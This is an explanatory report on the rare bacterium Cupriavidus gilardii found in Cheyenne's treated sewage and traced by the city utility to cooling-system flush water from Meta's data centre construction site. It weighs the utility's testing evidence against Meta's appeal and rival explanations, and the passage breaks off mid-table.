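# The rare bacterium in Cheyenne's sewers and Meta's AI data centre

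## What happened in Cheyenne, and who was involved

Early in 2026, laboratory staff in Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, found a rare bacterium in the city's treated sewage. The organism, *Cupriavidus gilardii* (*C. gilardii*), lives in soil and water and seldom infects people. The Cheyenne Board of Public Utilities, the public agency that runs the city's drinking water, sewers and recycled irrigation water, traced it to the construction site of an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is building the data centre and disputes this finding. The discharges from the site stopped in March. The public first heard of the bacterium on 26 June, in a press release that named no company. The utility named the source in July. By then it had taken its recycled water out of service for about two months, cleaned the system and restarted it.

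Milman (2026) reported in *The Guardian* that the waste water totalled 801,000 gallons and that officials took until July to stop accepting it. However, the utility's own timeline shows that it ordered a halt on 24 March. In July it issued a formal violation notice and widened the ban to cover the same kinds of waste water from any data centre in the city. *Hageman Demands Answers from Meta Over Data Center Water Contamination* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, also dates the loss of discharge rights to March and the naming of Meta to July.

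### The site

Meta's campus stands in the High Plains Business Park, off South Greeley Highway on the southern edge of Cheyenne. Cheyenne LEADS, the local economic development organisation, published the official outline on 2 July 2024 in *Meta announces New Data Center, a Major Investment, in Cheyenne, Wyoming*. It described an $800 million, 715,000-square-foot data centre on a 960-acre plot, with about 100 permanent jobs and an opening in 2027. Meta's own announcement, which the builder, Fortis Construction, reprinted in *Fortis Building Meta’s Cheyenne Campus*, puts the investment at more than $800 million.

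A larger size, about 800,000 square feet, also circulates. It appeared in Cowboy State Daily's *Exclusive Work Underway on Multibillion Dollar Meta Data Center in Wyoming* (2024), two months before Meta confirmed the project. Non-disclosure agreements still kept city and county officials silent, so the reporter had to rely partly on what neighbours had heard from building firms. The smaller figure is safer because it comes from Meta, and the City of Cheyenne also uses it in *Data Centers*, its information page for residents.

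It is less clear how far construction has got. *Meta Cheyenne* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates a late July 2026 operating date for the first two buildings and a capital cost so far of $5.8 billion, several times Meta's announced investment. The group works from satellite images. In its latest sharp one, from March, the first building's shell and cooling equipment looked complete, but the second building still lacked part of its roof. The image was taken within days of the utility's sampling visit on 18 March. With the first building nearly finished, one would expect a builder to be cleaning out new cooling pipes.

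### The utility, Fortis and Goat Systems

The Cheyenne Board of Public Utilities serves an estimated 75,000 people through about 25,000 connections, according to its federal grant application, *Advanced Metering Infrastructure (AMI) Expansion Project* (2024). The utility set the conditions for the discharge, received the waste water, searched for the source, issued the violation notice and paid for the cleaning, a cost it may try to recover. It knows its own pipes better than anyone else, but it is also the injured party, which is a reason to read its finding about the source as carefully as Meta's denial. A state laboratory, the Wyoming Public Health Laboratory, identified the bacterium, so that step was outside the utility's control.

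Fortis Construction, an Oregon firm, is the general contractor. Cheyenne is the seventh campus it has built or is building with Meta. Fortis confirmed to Heatmap, a news site on energy and climate, that it was responsible for discharging the water. According to Meta, Fortis also held the Temporary Authorization to Discharge, the utility's permission to put this water into the sewer (Tolman, *Meta appeals BOPU violation notice, disputes source of bacteria*, *Wyoming Tribune Eagle*). The dispute is over what was in the water and which company should answer for it, since nobody seriously contests that Fortis released it.

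The utility addressed its violation notice to neither Meta nor Fortis. It named Goat Systems LLC, and this company is hard to place. Tolman called it a contractor working on the campus, and so did Rogelberg (2026), in *Wyoming officials say Meta’s 715,000-square-foot data center is responsible*, an article for *Fortune*. A contractor is normally an outside firm that does a job for a client. What reporters have found out about Goat Systems fits that description poorly:

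- In May 2024 Cowboy State Daily reported that Goat Systems ran "Project Cosmo", the code name for the data centre, and that it had hired Fortis. That puts it on the client's side of the building contract.
- According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta officially announces data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming*, Goat Systems was a shell company through which Meta was doing business when the city council approved the project in November 2023. The Wyoming news site WyoFile described it in much the same way in July 2026, as a company Meta used before it unveiled its plans.
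- Heatmap found a firm registered in Delaware, with no website. The one person publicly connected with it works for a business that sets up such companies, and has links to others that handle Meta projects elsewhere in the country.

Other sources describe Goat Systems differently. *U.S. data centre construction discharge linked to rare bacterium in Cheyenne*, in Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine, calls it a subsidiary. The investment analysts Livingston and Veluppillai (2026) call it an affiliate in *How Wastewater Policies May Tighten Around Data Center Developers*. Tom's Hardware's *Meta data center water discharges suspended* describes it as the entity Meta uses to build the campus. The best evidence for "contractor" comes from Meta, which wrote in an email about the appeal, quoted by Tolman, that it valued its partnerships with "both contractors", apparently meaning Goat Systems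 and Fortis.

If Goat Systems is an independent contractor, the utility has accused one of Meta's suppliers, but if it is a shell, the utility has in effect accused Meta. A shell seems more likely, because Meta paid the $10,000 fine and argues on the company's behalf that Goat Systems did nothing on the site connected with the discharges, which would be an odd claim to make about a working building contractor. Calling it a "subsidiary" would imply ownership, and the public cannot learn who owns a company from its Delaware registration. The published facts support little more than describing Goat Systems as a company Meta used to do business.

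Reports also disagree about who filed the appeal. Willson (2026), in *Data centers face a new environmental concern*, wrote that Fortis did. WyoFile and Tolman attributed it to Meta, while *Cheyenne utility details wastewater contamination investigation tied to Meta contractor* (Wastewater Digest, 2026) named Goat Systems. The last two versions can both be right if Meta acts through Goat Systems. The grounds for the appeal are that the notice should not have named Goat Systems because Fortis held the permission. Fortis would have little reason to make that case against itself, so Willson's version is probably a mistake.

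### Where the water went

The utility supplies and meters water for customers inside the city limits, including data centres. The business park has been within those limits since the city annexed it in 2023. At the Meta site, the water went into a closed-loop cooling system, which circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes to carry heat away from the computers, much as coolant does in a car. Older designs let water evaporate instead. Before a closed-loop system goes into use, the builder fills the new pipes with water and drains them to remove debris, a process called fill-and-flush.

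Closed loops are attractive in Cheyenne because they need little water once they are full. The City of Cheyenne estimates that they cut a data centre's demand from about 5 million gallons a year to about 400,000, averaged over a flush and refill every three years. At that rate, the 801,000 gallons that went into the sewer would supply one data centre for about two years. But Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told Willson that a closed loop has little to do with how much water a site uses, which depends on whether the building then evaporates water to get rid of its heat.

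The used water ran from the site into the sanitary sewer, which also carries sewage from homes. The utility found the bacterium at both of the city's treatment plants, Dry Creek and Crow Creek. Some of the treated water, or effluent, from these plants flows into the creeks they are named after. The rest goes into the recycled water system, which the utility calls its reuse system. This separate network irrigates parks, golf courses and sports fields.

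The utility reported that the bacterium had reached both the creeks and the irrigated grass, and it was more worried about the grass. Frank Strong, who manages its engineering and water resources division, told the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* that irrigation turns the water into a spray, which raises the health risk.

Drinking water never took this route. It comes from reservoirs and wells, and the utility treats and distributes it separately. The two systems connect at one point, where the utility blends drinking water into its highly treated waste water to lower the salt content before irrigation (Kwan and Bassett, 2022, *One Water Issues*). Salt had been a local worry for some time. In the Associated Press's *Tree Deaths Attributed to Recycled Water*, officials named it as a possible reason spruces were dying in the city's parks and cemeteries.

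### Why recycled water matters in Cheyenne

Cheyenne lies on the High Plains at about 6,000 feet and gets 15.3 inches of rain and snow in an average year. About half of its water comes from 115 miles away, across the Continental Divide, the line along the Rocky Mountains that separates rivers draining toward the Pacific from those draining toward the Atlantic. The city gets this water through diversions and an exchange of water on paper, according to WyoFile's *As data centers flood Wyoming, water pollution fouls good faith*. This water falls under the Colorado River Compact, the agreement by which western states divide the river, where claims now exceed the water available. Cheyenne's rights there are junior, so holders of older rights get their water first in a shortage.

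On its page about data centres, the City of Cheyenne reports that it has rights to about 22,000 acre-feet of water a year and uses about 11,300 (an acre-foot is some 326,000 gallons). In its grant application, the utility warned that without the Colorado River water it could not meet even present demand. The two documents differ in tone because the page was meant to reassure residents and the application to win money, but their figures are compatible. If the city lost half of the 22,000 acre-feet, it would have about 11,000 left, slightly less than it now uses.

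Cheyenne has irrigated public spaces with recycled water since 2007 to spare its drinking water. When the utility shut that system down in the spring of 2026, it used drinking water to keep the grass alive. The incident therefore reduced the amount of drinking water available to the city but did not change its quality.

### Chronology

Most of these dates come from the timeline that the utility published in July, as reported by WyoFile, Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine and Wastewater Digest. Accounts differ on two of them. Several articles date the discovery to February, when the state laboratory identified the bacterium, although the utility's staff had noticed it in January. The utility dates the appeal to Friday 10 July, while the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* dates it to the following Monday.

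- Autumn 2025: Utility staff meet representatives of the Meta project to plan the fill-and-flush discharge.
- 15 January 2026: The utility's laboratory notices unfamiliar white colonies in routine tests of effluent.
- 23 February: The Wyoming Public Health Laboratory identifies the bacterium as *C. gilardii*.
- 18 March: Utility investigators take a water sample at the Meta site.
- 24 March: The state laboratory reports *C. gilardii* in that sample, and the utility orders Fortis to stop discharging.
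- 26 June: The utility issues its first press release, which blames an unnamed industrial user.
- 29 June: Irrigation with recycled water resumes after about two months of cleaning.
- 2 July: The utility issues a violation notice to Goat Systems.
- 10 July: Goat Systems appeals against the notice.
- 20 July: The utility publishes its timeline, answers to common questions and 612 pages of records.
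- 9 September: Milman reports that the appeal is still pending.

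## How a cooling system is filled and flushed, and what the waste water can carry

A data centre's computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant through cold plates, which are metal blocks mounted on the chips. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger. There, heat passes through thin metal walls that separate the coolant from the liquid in a second, much larger circuit of pipes. That liquid flows outdoors, gives up its heat to the air and returns cold.

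The word "closed" refers only to the pipes. Outdoors, an operator can cool them by blowing air over them with fans, as in a car radiator, or by spraying them with water that evaporates. Livingston and Veluppillai treat the spray as a standard part of a closed loop and point out that evaporation concentrates metals in the spray water.

Frank Strong of the utility said the first phase of Meta's campus has closed-loop cooling and the second will have evaporative cooling, according to Recently Heard's *Cheyenne BOPU Traces Rare Bacteria Discharge To Meta Data Center Contractor*, a repost of a *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* report. The disputed waste water came from the closed-loop phase.

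### From the first fill to the coolant

New pipework is dirty. Fitters cut and join it on site, soil and dust get in through open ends, and bare steel starts to rust in storage. The channels inside a cold plate can be narrower than a millimetre, so a little grit is enough to block them. The details of fill-and-flush, and of the treatment that follows it, vary with the contractor and the metal, but the work usually runs in this order:

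1. The crew fills the pipes with water and checks them for leaks under pressure.
2. Pumps drive the water round quickly enough to lift dirt off the pipe walls. Mesh strainers catch the larger pieces, and temporary bypasses keep the dirty water away from the cold plates and heat exchangers.
3. The crew drains the pipes and refills them until the water runs clear.
4. Cleaning chemicals strip off oil, flux and rust. A further treatment passivates the metal, which means giving it a thin surface layer that resists corrosion. On stainless steel, an acid removes loose iron so that a film of chromium oxide can form. On carbon steel and copper, other chemicals lay down a protective film.
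5. After a last rinse, the crew fills the loop with its permanent coolant, which contains corrosion inhibitors and often an agent against microbes.

Every drain and rinse produces waste water, so a project can discharge several times the volume that its pipes hold.

Public sources confirm only parts of this sequence for Cheyenne. The *Tribune Eagle* report describes a flush that circulates purified water to remove construction debris, flux residue and pipe scale, after which the water is drained and fresh coolant added. International Business Times' *Meta's 'Good Neighbour' Image Crumbles* lists welding residue instead of flux. Flux usually suggests soldered or brazed copper and welding suggests steel, and the two metals contaminate water differently. Neither article identifies the metal used in Meta's pipes.

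The evidence for passivation is indirect. Tolman reported that a consultant for Fortis had tested "passivation water" among other samples, so somebody had presumably treated pipes on the site or was about to. It is not known which chemicals they used or whether any of that water reached the sewer. Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine reported that the utility's staff requested details of the chemicals and additives at the planning meeting in autumn 2025, but the article does not include the answer.

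Strong said the builders had bought the water from the utility, while the *Tribune Eagle* and Fortune (2026) describe flush water as purified. Both can be true if somebody purified city water before it went into the pipes. That would matter for bacteria, because purifying water generally removes the disinfectant too.

### What the flush water can pick up

| Substance | Usual origin | What is on record for Cheyenne |
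|---|---|---|
| Grit, rust and pipe scale | Cutting, storage, open pipe ends | The stated reason for the flush; news accounts give no amounts |
| Flux and welding residue | Joints made on site | Part of the press descriptions of the flush |
| Dissolved copper, iron or zinc | Corrosion of bare metal, faster in acidic water | An outside engineer's worry; news accounts give no test results |
| Cleaning and passivation chemicals | The cleaning work itself | Samples of passivation water; products unknown |
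| Bacteria | Fill water, soil, air | *C. gilardii* in a sample from the site's tank, according to the utility; Meta disputes the finding |
| Glycol | The permanent coolant, so not normally the first flush | A general concern of the utility, not a reported finding |

The engineer is Jonathan Brand, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Wyoming, whose name Willson spells Brant. He told Heatmap that a business using water around a lot of metal, such as a plating works, usually has to test the water before sending it to a city sewer. From the utility's account, he guessed that nobody had tested the water here. He worried about residual metals, which a sewage plant does not normally test for. He called the bacterium "the canary they saw" and said other things might have entered the sewer with it.

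Metals are a problem for a sewage plant because they do not break down, they collect in the sludge, and at high enough levels they poison the bacteria that treat the sewage. But Brand was reasoning from how such systems behave and had no measurements from this one. Willson quotes him as finding "scant actual hard data" on what data centre waste water contains.

But Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, told Heatmap that a test before the release had seemed fine and that bacteria had then grown in the water. The utility had also set sampling protocols at the autumn meeting. Both points count against Brand's guess that no testing took place, but they don't answer his question about metals, because Collins did not say what the test covered. The records the utility released in July may contain the answer, though WyoFile's report on them mentions no metals results.

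The presence of *C. gilardii* is weak evidence that the water contained metals. The utility describes the bacterium as highly resistant to metals, but an organism that tolerates metals can also live without them.

The Guardian's *Data centers now facing backlash over contaminated wastewater* (2026) notes that closed loops can also contain PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals linked to several health problems. It reports no PFAS from the Cheyenne site. It also says cooling water is released to stop minerals building up, which is routine in evaporative systems but has little to do with the first flush of a sealed one.

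### Why glycol worries the utility

Strong told the *Tribune Eagle* that he was concerned about more than the bacterium, because closed loops can contain glycol and other chemicals that city sewage plants are not designed to process. Glycol is an antifreeze, and at high enough concentrations it also inhibits microbial growth. Tom's Hardware reports that the coolant for Nvidia's Rubin computers is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol.

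Propylene glycol does break down in a sewage plant, but this takes a lot of oxygen. The plant's bacteria use oxygen to digest organic matter, and operators supply it by blowing air into the tanks. Based on its chemical formula, each gram of propylene glycol needs about 1.7 grams of oxygen to break down completely, so a litre of coolant at 25% needs roughly 430 grams. A litre of ordinary household sewage needs about half a gram. On those figures, a thousand gallons of coolant would need as much oxygen as some 860,000 gallons of sewage. A plant might cope if the coolant arrived slowly over several weeks, but a sudden release could leave its bacteria short of oxygen. Some of the corrosion inhibitors in coolant also resist biological treatment.

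This risk comes mainly from leaks, repairs and later draining, after the permanent coolant has gone in. It helps explain why the utility's July ban covers closed-loop cooling as well as fill-and-flush. Companies with such systems must now build separate drains, including the floor drains near the cooling equipment, that lead to storage tanks.

### Bacteria in standing water

City water usually contains a little disinfectant, which keeps bacteria in check while the water keeps moving. When water stands still in a pipe, the disinfectant reacts with metal and dirt and fades, often within days. Bacteria that came in with the water, or with soil on the pipes, can then settle on the pipe walls, multiply and surround themselves with slime, forming a biofilm. They can feed on traces of oil and flux. The slime shields them from disinfectant, and pieces of it break off from time to time, so water from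 the same pipe may test clean one day and contaminated the next.

Growth of this kind would fit the mayor's account. A population that doubles only once a day, which is slow for bacteria, grows about a millionfold in twenty days if its food lasts. A test at the start could easily miss bacteria that would be detectable twenty days later.

Brand suspected the same thing. He compared the inside of the looping pipes to a petri dish and feared that the bacterium had multiplied there before the flush. Some of the conditions for growth certainly existed. Tolman's list of the consultant's samples includes stagnant water from uncleaned systems, although the consultant took the samples after the discharges had stopped and, according to Meta, found no bacteria in them. WyoFile also mentions a "predischarge storage tank", where water stood before it entered the sewer. Nobody has reported finding a biofilm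 in the pipes or the tank, however, so growth on the site is plausible but unconfirmed.

It would also not explain where the first cells came from, and Strong said he did not know. Betsey Hale, who heads Cheyenne LEADS, stressed that the bacterium occurs in nature and that the builders had not created it. She is right, but a construction site could still cause trouble by letting the bacterium grow in warm, still water during a delay of a few weeks.

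### The 801,000 gallons

The Guardian cites no document or official for its figure of 801,000 gallons discharged. It also implies that all of that water contained the bacterium, which a sample from one tank in March could not establish.

The size of the first flush, 801,000 gallons, is believable for a large site. The City of Cheyenne's yearly average for a closed-loop data centre adds up to 1.2 million gallons over each three-year cycle, which is in the same range.

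The discharge was about 2.5 acre-feet. Zahn's *$1.2 billion data center breaks ground in Cheyenne*, apparently from autumn 2025, quotes Mayor Collins as saying that all the city's data centres use around 140 acre-feet a year, or 45.6 million gallons. The discharge equals 1.8% of that. According to Bleizeffer's *Amid growing concern, data center developers insist they won’t stress Wyoming water*, by May 2026 Collins was putting the figure at about 200 acre-feet, which lowers the share to 1.2%. He said 200 acre-feet was 1.48% of the city's consumption, which implies a total of some 13,500 acre-feet. The City's page for residents gives about 11,300, but the discharge is a tiny share of either total.

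The flush used about as much water as one of Cheyenne's existing data centres uses in two months. Bleizeffer counts 13 large data centres in the city, which together use 200 acre-feet a year. That averages about 5 million gallons a year each, which matches the City's estimate for the older, evaporative designs. The daily average is under 14,000 gallons per data centre, far below the Guardian's figure of about 300,000 gallons for a mid-sized one. At the Guardian's rate, the flush would amount to less than three days' use.

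The discharge lasted until about 24 March. If the site was the source of the colonies that the utility's laboratory noticed on 15 January, the discharge had begun by then and averaged less than 12,000 gallons a day, in a city that uses about 10 million. That much dilution would greatly weaken a dose of copper or glycol, but it offers much less protection against a living organism, which can multiply after it arrives.

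### Does closed-loop cooling use almost no water?

Developers in Wyoming say these systems need little water. Jeff Blau, chief executive of Related Companies, said his firm's new data centre in Cheyenne would draw its water for "about six bathrooms", less than a restaurant uses. Another developer told Collins that its cooling would need as much water as eight family homes. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft describes systems that are filled once during construction and then recirculate the same water.

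All of these claims concern a data centre in operation. In Zahn's article, Blau's prediction applies to the site "following construction". Governor Mark Gordon dropped that condition at the same ceremony and spoke of "a data center that will not be using water". The Cheyenne discharge contradicts Gordon's statement but not Blau's, because Meta's data centre was not yet running.

In a letter to Meta's chief executive quoted by WyoFile, Representative Harriet Hageman said she was "even more concerned" because the contamination had seemingly come from a system sold as the answer to high water use. Her complaint is partly fair, since a closed loop must be filled before it can run, and developers promoting these systems focus on how much water goes in and neglect what comes out. But they are right about quantity. Even with the flush included, a closed loop that sheds its heat to dry air would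 use far less water over several years than an evaporative system. Cheyenne probably lost more water afterwards, when the utility spent two months watering grass with drinking water.

The low-water claim also does not hold where the operator cools the loop with an evaporative spray, and it will not apply to the second phase of Meta's campus. Closed loops use more electricity, as KSL's *Closed-loop cooling systems save water but can be a drain on electricity* reports, and some ways of generating electricity consume water elsewhere.

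Cooling systems need refilling because the coolant's inhibitors wear out and repairs can mean emptying part of the system. The City of Cheyenne assumes a flush and refill every three years, while industry representatives told Wyoming legislators that a mix of propylene glycol and water needs refilling only once every six years. Gary Brown, a Republican state representative from Cheyenne, said that loops may run untouched after the first fill in a laboratory, but doubted that they do in practice.

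Cheyenne has little experience of its own to settle the matter. Erin Lamb, the utility's spokeswoman, believed that all the data centres now running in the city used evaporative cooling, and Strong knew of no earlier fill-and-flush discharge. A loop that Meta fills in 2026 would be due for draining in about 2029, based on the City's three-year estimate. If the July ban still stands then, the operator will have to store the water, which may contain glycol, or truck it away.

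## The utility's laboratory and field tests

The utility's laboratory came across *C. gilardii* during routine faecal coliform tests, which check treated sewage for gut bacteria. In January 2026, staff testing effluent from the Dry Creek and Crow Creek plants noticed white colonies that they could not identify, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine. Jonathan Brant, the University of Wyoming engineer whose name Heatmap spells Brand, told Willson that he wondered why the utility was testing for this bacterium at all. The utility had not set out to test for it, and Frank Strong said in the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* interview that RecentlyHeard reposted, "This isn't something we normally test for."

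The Guardian reports instead that the routine test was of water leaving the Meta site, which would have pointed to the source at once. According to the utility, the colonies appeared at the other end of the sewers, where waste water from across the city had already mixed. Investigators did not sample the site until almost nine weeks later.

### How a faecal coliform plate works

Faecal coliforms live in the guts of people and other warm-blooded animals. Most are harmless, but if they are alive in treated water, more dangerous sewage microbes may have survived too. Counting coliforms is much easier than testing for every germ separately.

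In the most common version of the test, an analyst draws a measured volume of water through a filter with pores too small for bacteria to pass, then lays the filter on a dish of nutrient jelly and keeps it at 44.5 °C for about 24 hours. Each living cell that can grow there multiplies into a colony large enough to see. The heat keeps most soil and water bacteria from growing, and bile salts in the jelly hold back many of the rest. The jelly also contains a dye and the sugar lactose. Faecal coliforms ferment the lactose into acid, which makes the dye turn their colonies blue. The analyst then counts the blue colonies.

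These conditions inhibit other bacteria but do not exclude them all. *C. gilardii* is Gram-negative, so its outer membrane gives it some protection from bile salts. It does not ferment lactose, so its colonies would stay pale or white. Many other species would look the same, so colour alone could not identify it. News accounts omit the type of jelly and the temperature that the utility used. If the temperature was the usual 44.5 °C, the Cheyenne bacterium tolerates heat better than most soil bacteria do.

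Because the dish is meant to suppress such organisms, an unknown share of the cells will fail to grow, and a small number in the water could easily go undetected. *C. gilardii* had reached the plants by 15 January, but it may therefore have arrived days or weeks earlier.

The older dishes are still useful as a rough comparison. The utility's staff run this test routinely, and Strong said they had not seen the bacterium before. If *C. gilardii* had been present in similar numbers for years, somebody would probably have noticed the white colonies, although an analyst counting blue colonies has little reason to record the others. The lack of earlier sightings therefore suggests that something in the sewage had changed by mid-January.

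### Identifying the species

The utility sent samples to the Wyoming Public Health Laboratory on 12 February, four weeks after it first noticed the colonies. WyoFile, which gives the fullest account of the utility's 13-page timeline, does not explain the wait. Strong said only that the staff "had to go through quite a process" to find out what the organism was. A water utility's laboratory counts familiar indicator bacteria and seldom has to identify an unfamiliar one, so some delay is understandable. But by the time the utility had a suspect, the bacterium had established itself in the biological treatment stage of both plants.

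To identify a species, a laboratory first needs a pure culture. An analyst touches a single colony with a sterile loop, spreads the cells thinly over a fresh dish and lets them grow again, repeating this until every colony looks alike. After that the laboratory has several options:

- Biochemical panels test which sugars and other compounds the bacterium can use. They are cheap, but they can misname rare species whose reactions resemble those of commoner ones.
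- Mass spectrometry of proteins takes minutes. A laser knocks proteins off a smear of cells, an instrument measures their masses, and software compares the pattern with a library of known species. The result is only as good as the library, and libraries hold few examples of rare bacteria.
- Sequencing of the 16S gene, which all bacteria carry, compares about 1,500 letters of DNA with reference sequences. Close relatives can differ by only a handful of those letters.
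- Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of the bacterium's DNA, several million letters, and gives the firmest answer.

The state laboratory reported *C. gilardii* on 23 February, 11 days after the utility sent the samples. That was enough time for any of these methods, and the news accounts do not say which one the laboratory used. The method matters a little because a quick test might confuse *C. gilardii* with its close relatives.

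There is little reason to doubt the species identification, however. The state laboratory reported the same species a month later in the sample from the Meta site, and Meta has not proposed a different one. Tolman reported that Meta's appeal does not deny that the bacterium was in the waste water system. WyoFile interpreted the appeal more broadly, as a challenge to the discovery itself, but the complaint it describes is that Meta had not received the quality-control data, which Meta could say whatever the species was.

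### The sample of 18 March

The utility began looking for an industrial source in March. It looked first at newer dischargers, particularly the Meta site because it was the newest industrial user of the sewers. A sample investigators took there on 18 March grew white colonies in the laboratory. On 24 March the state laboratory reported that the sample contained *C. gilardii*. That same day, the utility told Fortis to stop discharging.

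Accounts differ on where the investigators filled the bottle. WyoFile's report on the timeline gives the location as a "predischarge storage tank", while Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine places it at the outfall, where the site's waste water enters the sewer. Meta's appeal refers to a "discharge point". These may all be the same place, such as a tap where the tank empties into the sewer pipe. If they are not, a sample from the tank would be better evidence. Slime on the wall of a sewer pipe can contaminate water at an outfall, but sewage does not normally flow back up into a tank that drains into the sewer.

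If the result is correct, living *C. gilardii* was in water that the site was about to release, or was already releasing, on 18 March. That would be more than circumstantial support for Strong's statement that the discharged water contained the bacterium. The bacterium could have come from the fill water, soil in the pipes, or the tank, if another site had used it before. Bryce Dorr, a utility engineer, told the city council in July that nobody had evidence of anyone adding the bacterium on purpose. He also said, nearly two weeks after the violation notice, that the utility was "still trying to understand what happened".

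One objection in the appeal is that the utility has not shown the sample to be representative of the discharge or of the fill-and-flush work. The objection is fair with regard to quantity, because a sample taken on one day does not establish how many cells were in the water in January or whether every batch contained them. It is weaker on whether the bacterium entered the sewer from the site at all, because a tank of water awaiting release is a sensible place to look.

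Meta also asks whether contaminated sampling equipment could have produced the result. The worry is reasonable, because the utility's staff had been handling effluent containing *C. gilardii* for two months. Investigators usually guard against this with a field blank. They take sterile water to the site, pour it into a sample bottle with the same equipment, and test it alongside the real sample. If the blank grows nothing, the equipment was probably clean. They may also fill two bottles from the same tank to see whether the results agree.

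News accounts do not mention a blank or a duplicate from 18 March. Wyoming Public Media's *Meta appeals Board of Public Utilities Notice of Violation regarding bacterial contamination* (2026) reports that Meta complained the utility had withheld sampling data and analytical reports. The utility released its 612 pages of records on 20 July, after Meta filed the appeal. The Guardian reported in September that Meta welcomed the release but still questioned whether the tests were valid.

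### Could so small a discharge show up at the plants?

If the site was already discharging in mid-January, the city's other waste water would have diluted its average daily release at least 800 times.

The water from the site would have needed about 8 cells per millilitre to leave one cell in every 100 millilitres of effluent, if none died or multiplied on the way. If treatment killed or removed 999 of every 1,000 cells, the water would have needed about 8,000 per millilitre. Water that has stood in pipes for weeks can contain at least that many bacteria, though usually of several species. According to the utility, the bacterium also multiplied inside the plants, so fewer cells might have been enough.

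Dilution is therefore not a reason to doubt the utility's conclusion. Comparing cell counts from the tank and the plants would be a better test, but the news coverage doesn't include these counts.

### Where else the utility looked

It was sensible to start the search at the Meta site, because an unfamiliar organism had appeared in the sewage and the site was the newest user of the sewers. But if the search also ended there, finding the bacterium at the site would not show whether it was also present elsewhere.

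How much this weakens the finding depends on how common *C. gilardii* is in waste water from similar sites. Suppose, for illustration, that before sampling, the investigators gave the Meta site a 20% chance of being the source, and that a tank at the true source would test positive 80% of the time. If 2% of tanks at other sites would also test positive, the March result raises the chance to about 91%. If 40% would, the chance rises to only 33%.

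Nobody has published the real figure. Kendra Sveum, operations director at Loudoun Water, which serves more than 200 data centres in northern Virginia, told Willson that her utility had never had a problem with bacteria in the centres' discharges. This is weak evidence of a low figure, because a utility would not find *C. gilardii* unless it looked for it or happened to notice it on a dish. But the bacterium lives in soil and groundwater, and Brant said it is known for multiplying where copper is present. Construction sites have plenty of soil and often a lot of copper pipe, so the bacterium could be fairly common in water from building work even if it is rare in a city's sewage.

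The standard way to narrow this down is to work upstream. Investigators open manholes along the main sewers, sample each junction and follow the branch that tests positive. Ideally they end with a positive sample just below one customer's connection and a negative one just above it. This can work even weeks later, because bacteria may settle in the sewer downstream of the source and keep producing positive samples there, but they do not easily spread against the flow.

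The utility may have done some of this. It described "extensive field investigations and targeted sampling", and Wastewater Digest reports months of sampling throughout the waste water and recycled water systems. However, much of that sampling was done to check the clean-up. The published summaries do not give the number of other industrial users or sewer branches the utility tested before 24 March, or the results. The phrase "newer industrial dischargers" implies that the utility considered more than one company, but the summaries give a result only for the Meta site.

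Other sewer branches matter because the white colonies appeared at both treatment plants, and a building site normally drains to only one. Some utilities can divert sewage or pump sludge between plants, so a single discharge could contaminate both. Such a link between Cheyenne's plants would explain the finding. Without one, there was probably a second source, or the bacterium travelled by some route other than the sewers. The utility presumably considered this, but the press summaries don't include it.

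A genetic comparison would also help. The public evidence so far shows only that the bacteria from the plants and from the site belong to the same species, and members of a species can be distantly related. A laboratory could sequence both genomes and count the differences between them. Bacteria that descend from the same recent population usually differ by very few DNA letters, while unrelated members of a species differ by thousands. State public health laboratories already use this method to trace outbreaks of food poisoning.

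No news account mentions such a comparison in Cheyenne. If the laboratory froze the colonies from February and March, it could still make one. A close match would make it very unlikely that the site and the plants acquired the bacterium independently. It would not show which way the bacterium travelled, because both could have received it from a third place. A clear mismatch would badly weaken the utility's case, unless the site released more than one strain.

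### When the site began to discharge

The simplest way to check the utility's conclusion is to find out when Fortis first discharged water from the site. The colonies seen on 15 January grew from effluent that had left the plants about a day earlier. If Fortis's first discharge came after that effluent left, the site cannot have caused those colonies, even if the March sample was sound.

Coverage of the timeline does not give the date of the first discharge, which fell between the planning meeting in autumn 2025 and the end of the discharges in March. The utility and Fortis should both know the exact date. The Temporary Authorization to Discharge presumably carries a date, and somebody must have metered or logged the water to get the total of 801,000 gallons.

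If the site did cause the first colonies, it was releasing water, perhaps with breaks, over at least 68 days. That seems long for what Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, described to Willson as a "one-time step". Brant also expected fill-and-flush to be quick, and questioned why the bacterium would have had time to multiply in the pipes. But work on a large campus could take ten weeks if the crew flushed one section of pipe after another, and the bacterium would then have had time to multiply in water standing in the later sections.

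Some indirect evidence suggests that the discharge began early enough. The utility had issued the authorization, so it could easily have checked that the dates fit before it accused anyone. Meta could also have learned the date from Fortis, and a start after 15 January would be an excellent defence, but Meta's appeal, as reported, does not include it. This omission means little in early July, because the utility was then still telling reporters that it had found the bacterium in February. But the January date has been public since 20 July, and Meta's reported objections have still been about the quality of the tests. The first discharge was therefore probably before mid-January, though a dated entry in the site's discharge log would be far better evidence.

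## Negative tests by Meta's side, and rival explanations of the source

The utility's case relies heavily on a sample its investigators took at the Meta site on 18 March. The utility stopped the discharges six days later, and Fortis then hired an outside consultant to test water from the site. The consultant ran four rounds of tests and, according to Meta, never found *C. gilardii*. Meta also cites at least one negative test that its side ran jointly with the utility. Tolman reported that Meta also says in its appeal that a "third-party water vendor" did not find the bacterium.

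### What the consultant tested

Press reports give no dates for the four rounds of testing. Meta was already citing negative results on 2 July, in the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* story that Recently Heard reposted, and it referred to four rounds in an email on 15 July. Fortis described the testing to Heatmap as "ongoing", so there may have been more rounds since.

Meta lists five kinds of sample but does not explain why the consultant chose them, so the second column of the table is inferred from the type of sample.

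| Sample | What it could reveal | Limits of a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge samples | Whether water leaving the site contained the bacterium | Probably later water, since Fortis was by then hauling its waste water away |
| Passivation water | Whether the bacterium survived the treatment of the metal | The treatment chemicals may kill bacteria that live happily in plain flush water |
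| Source water | Whether the bacterium arrived with the fill water | A few cells in a large volume are easy to miss |
| Stagnant water from uncleaned systems | Whether the bacterium grew in pipes before a flush | Not the same pipes as those already flushed |
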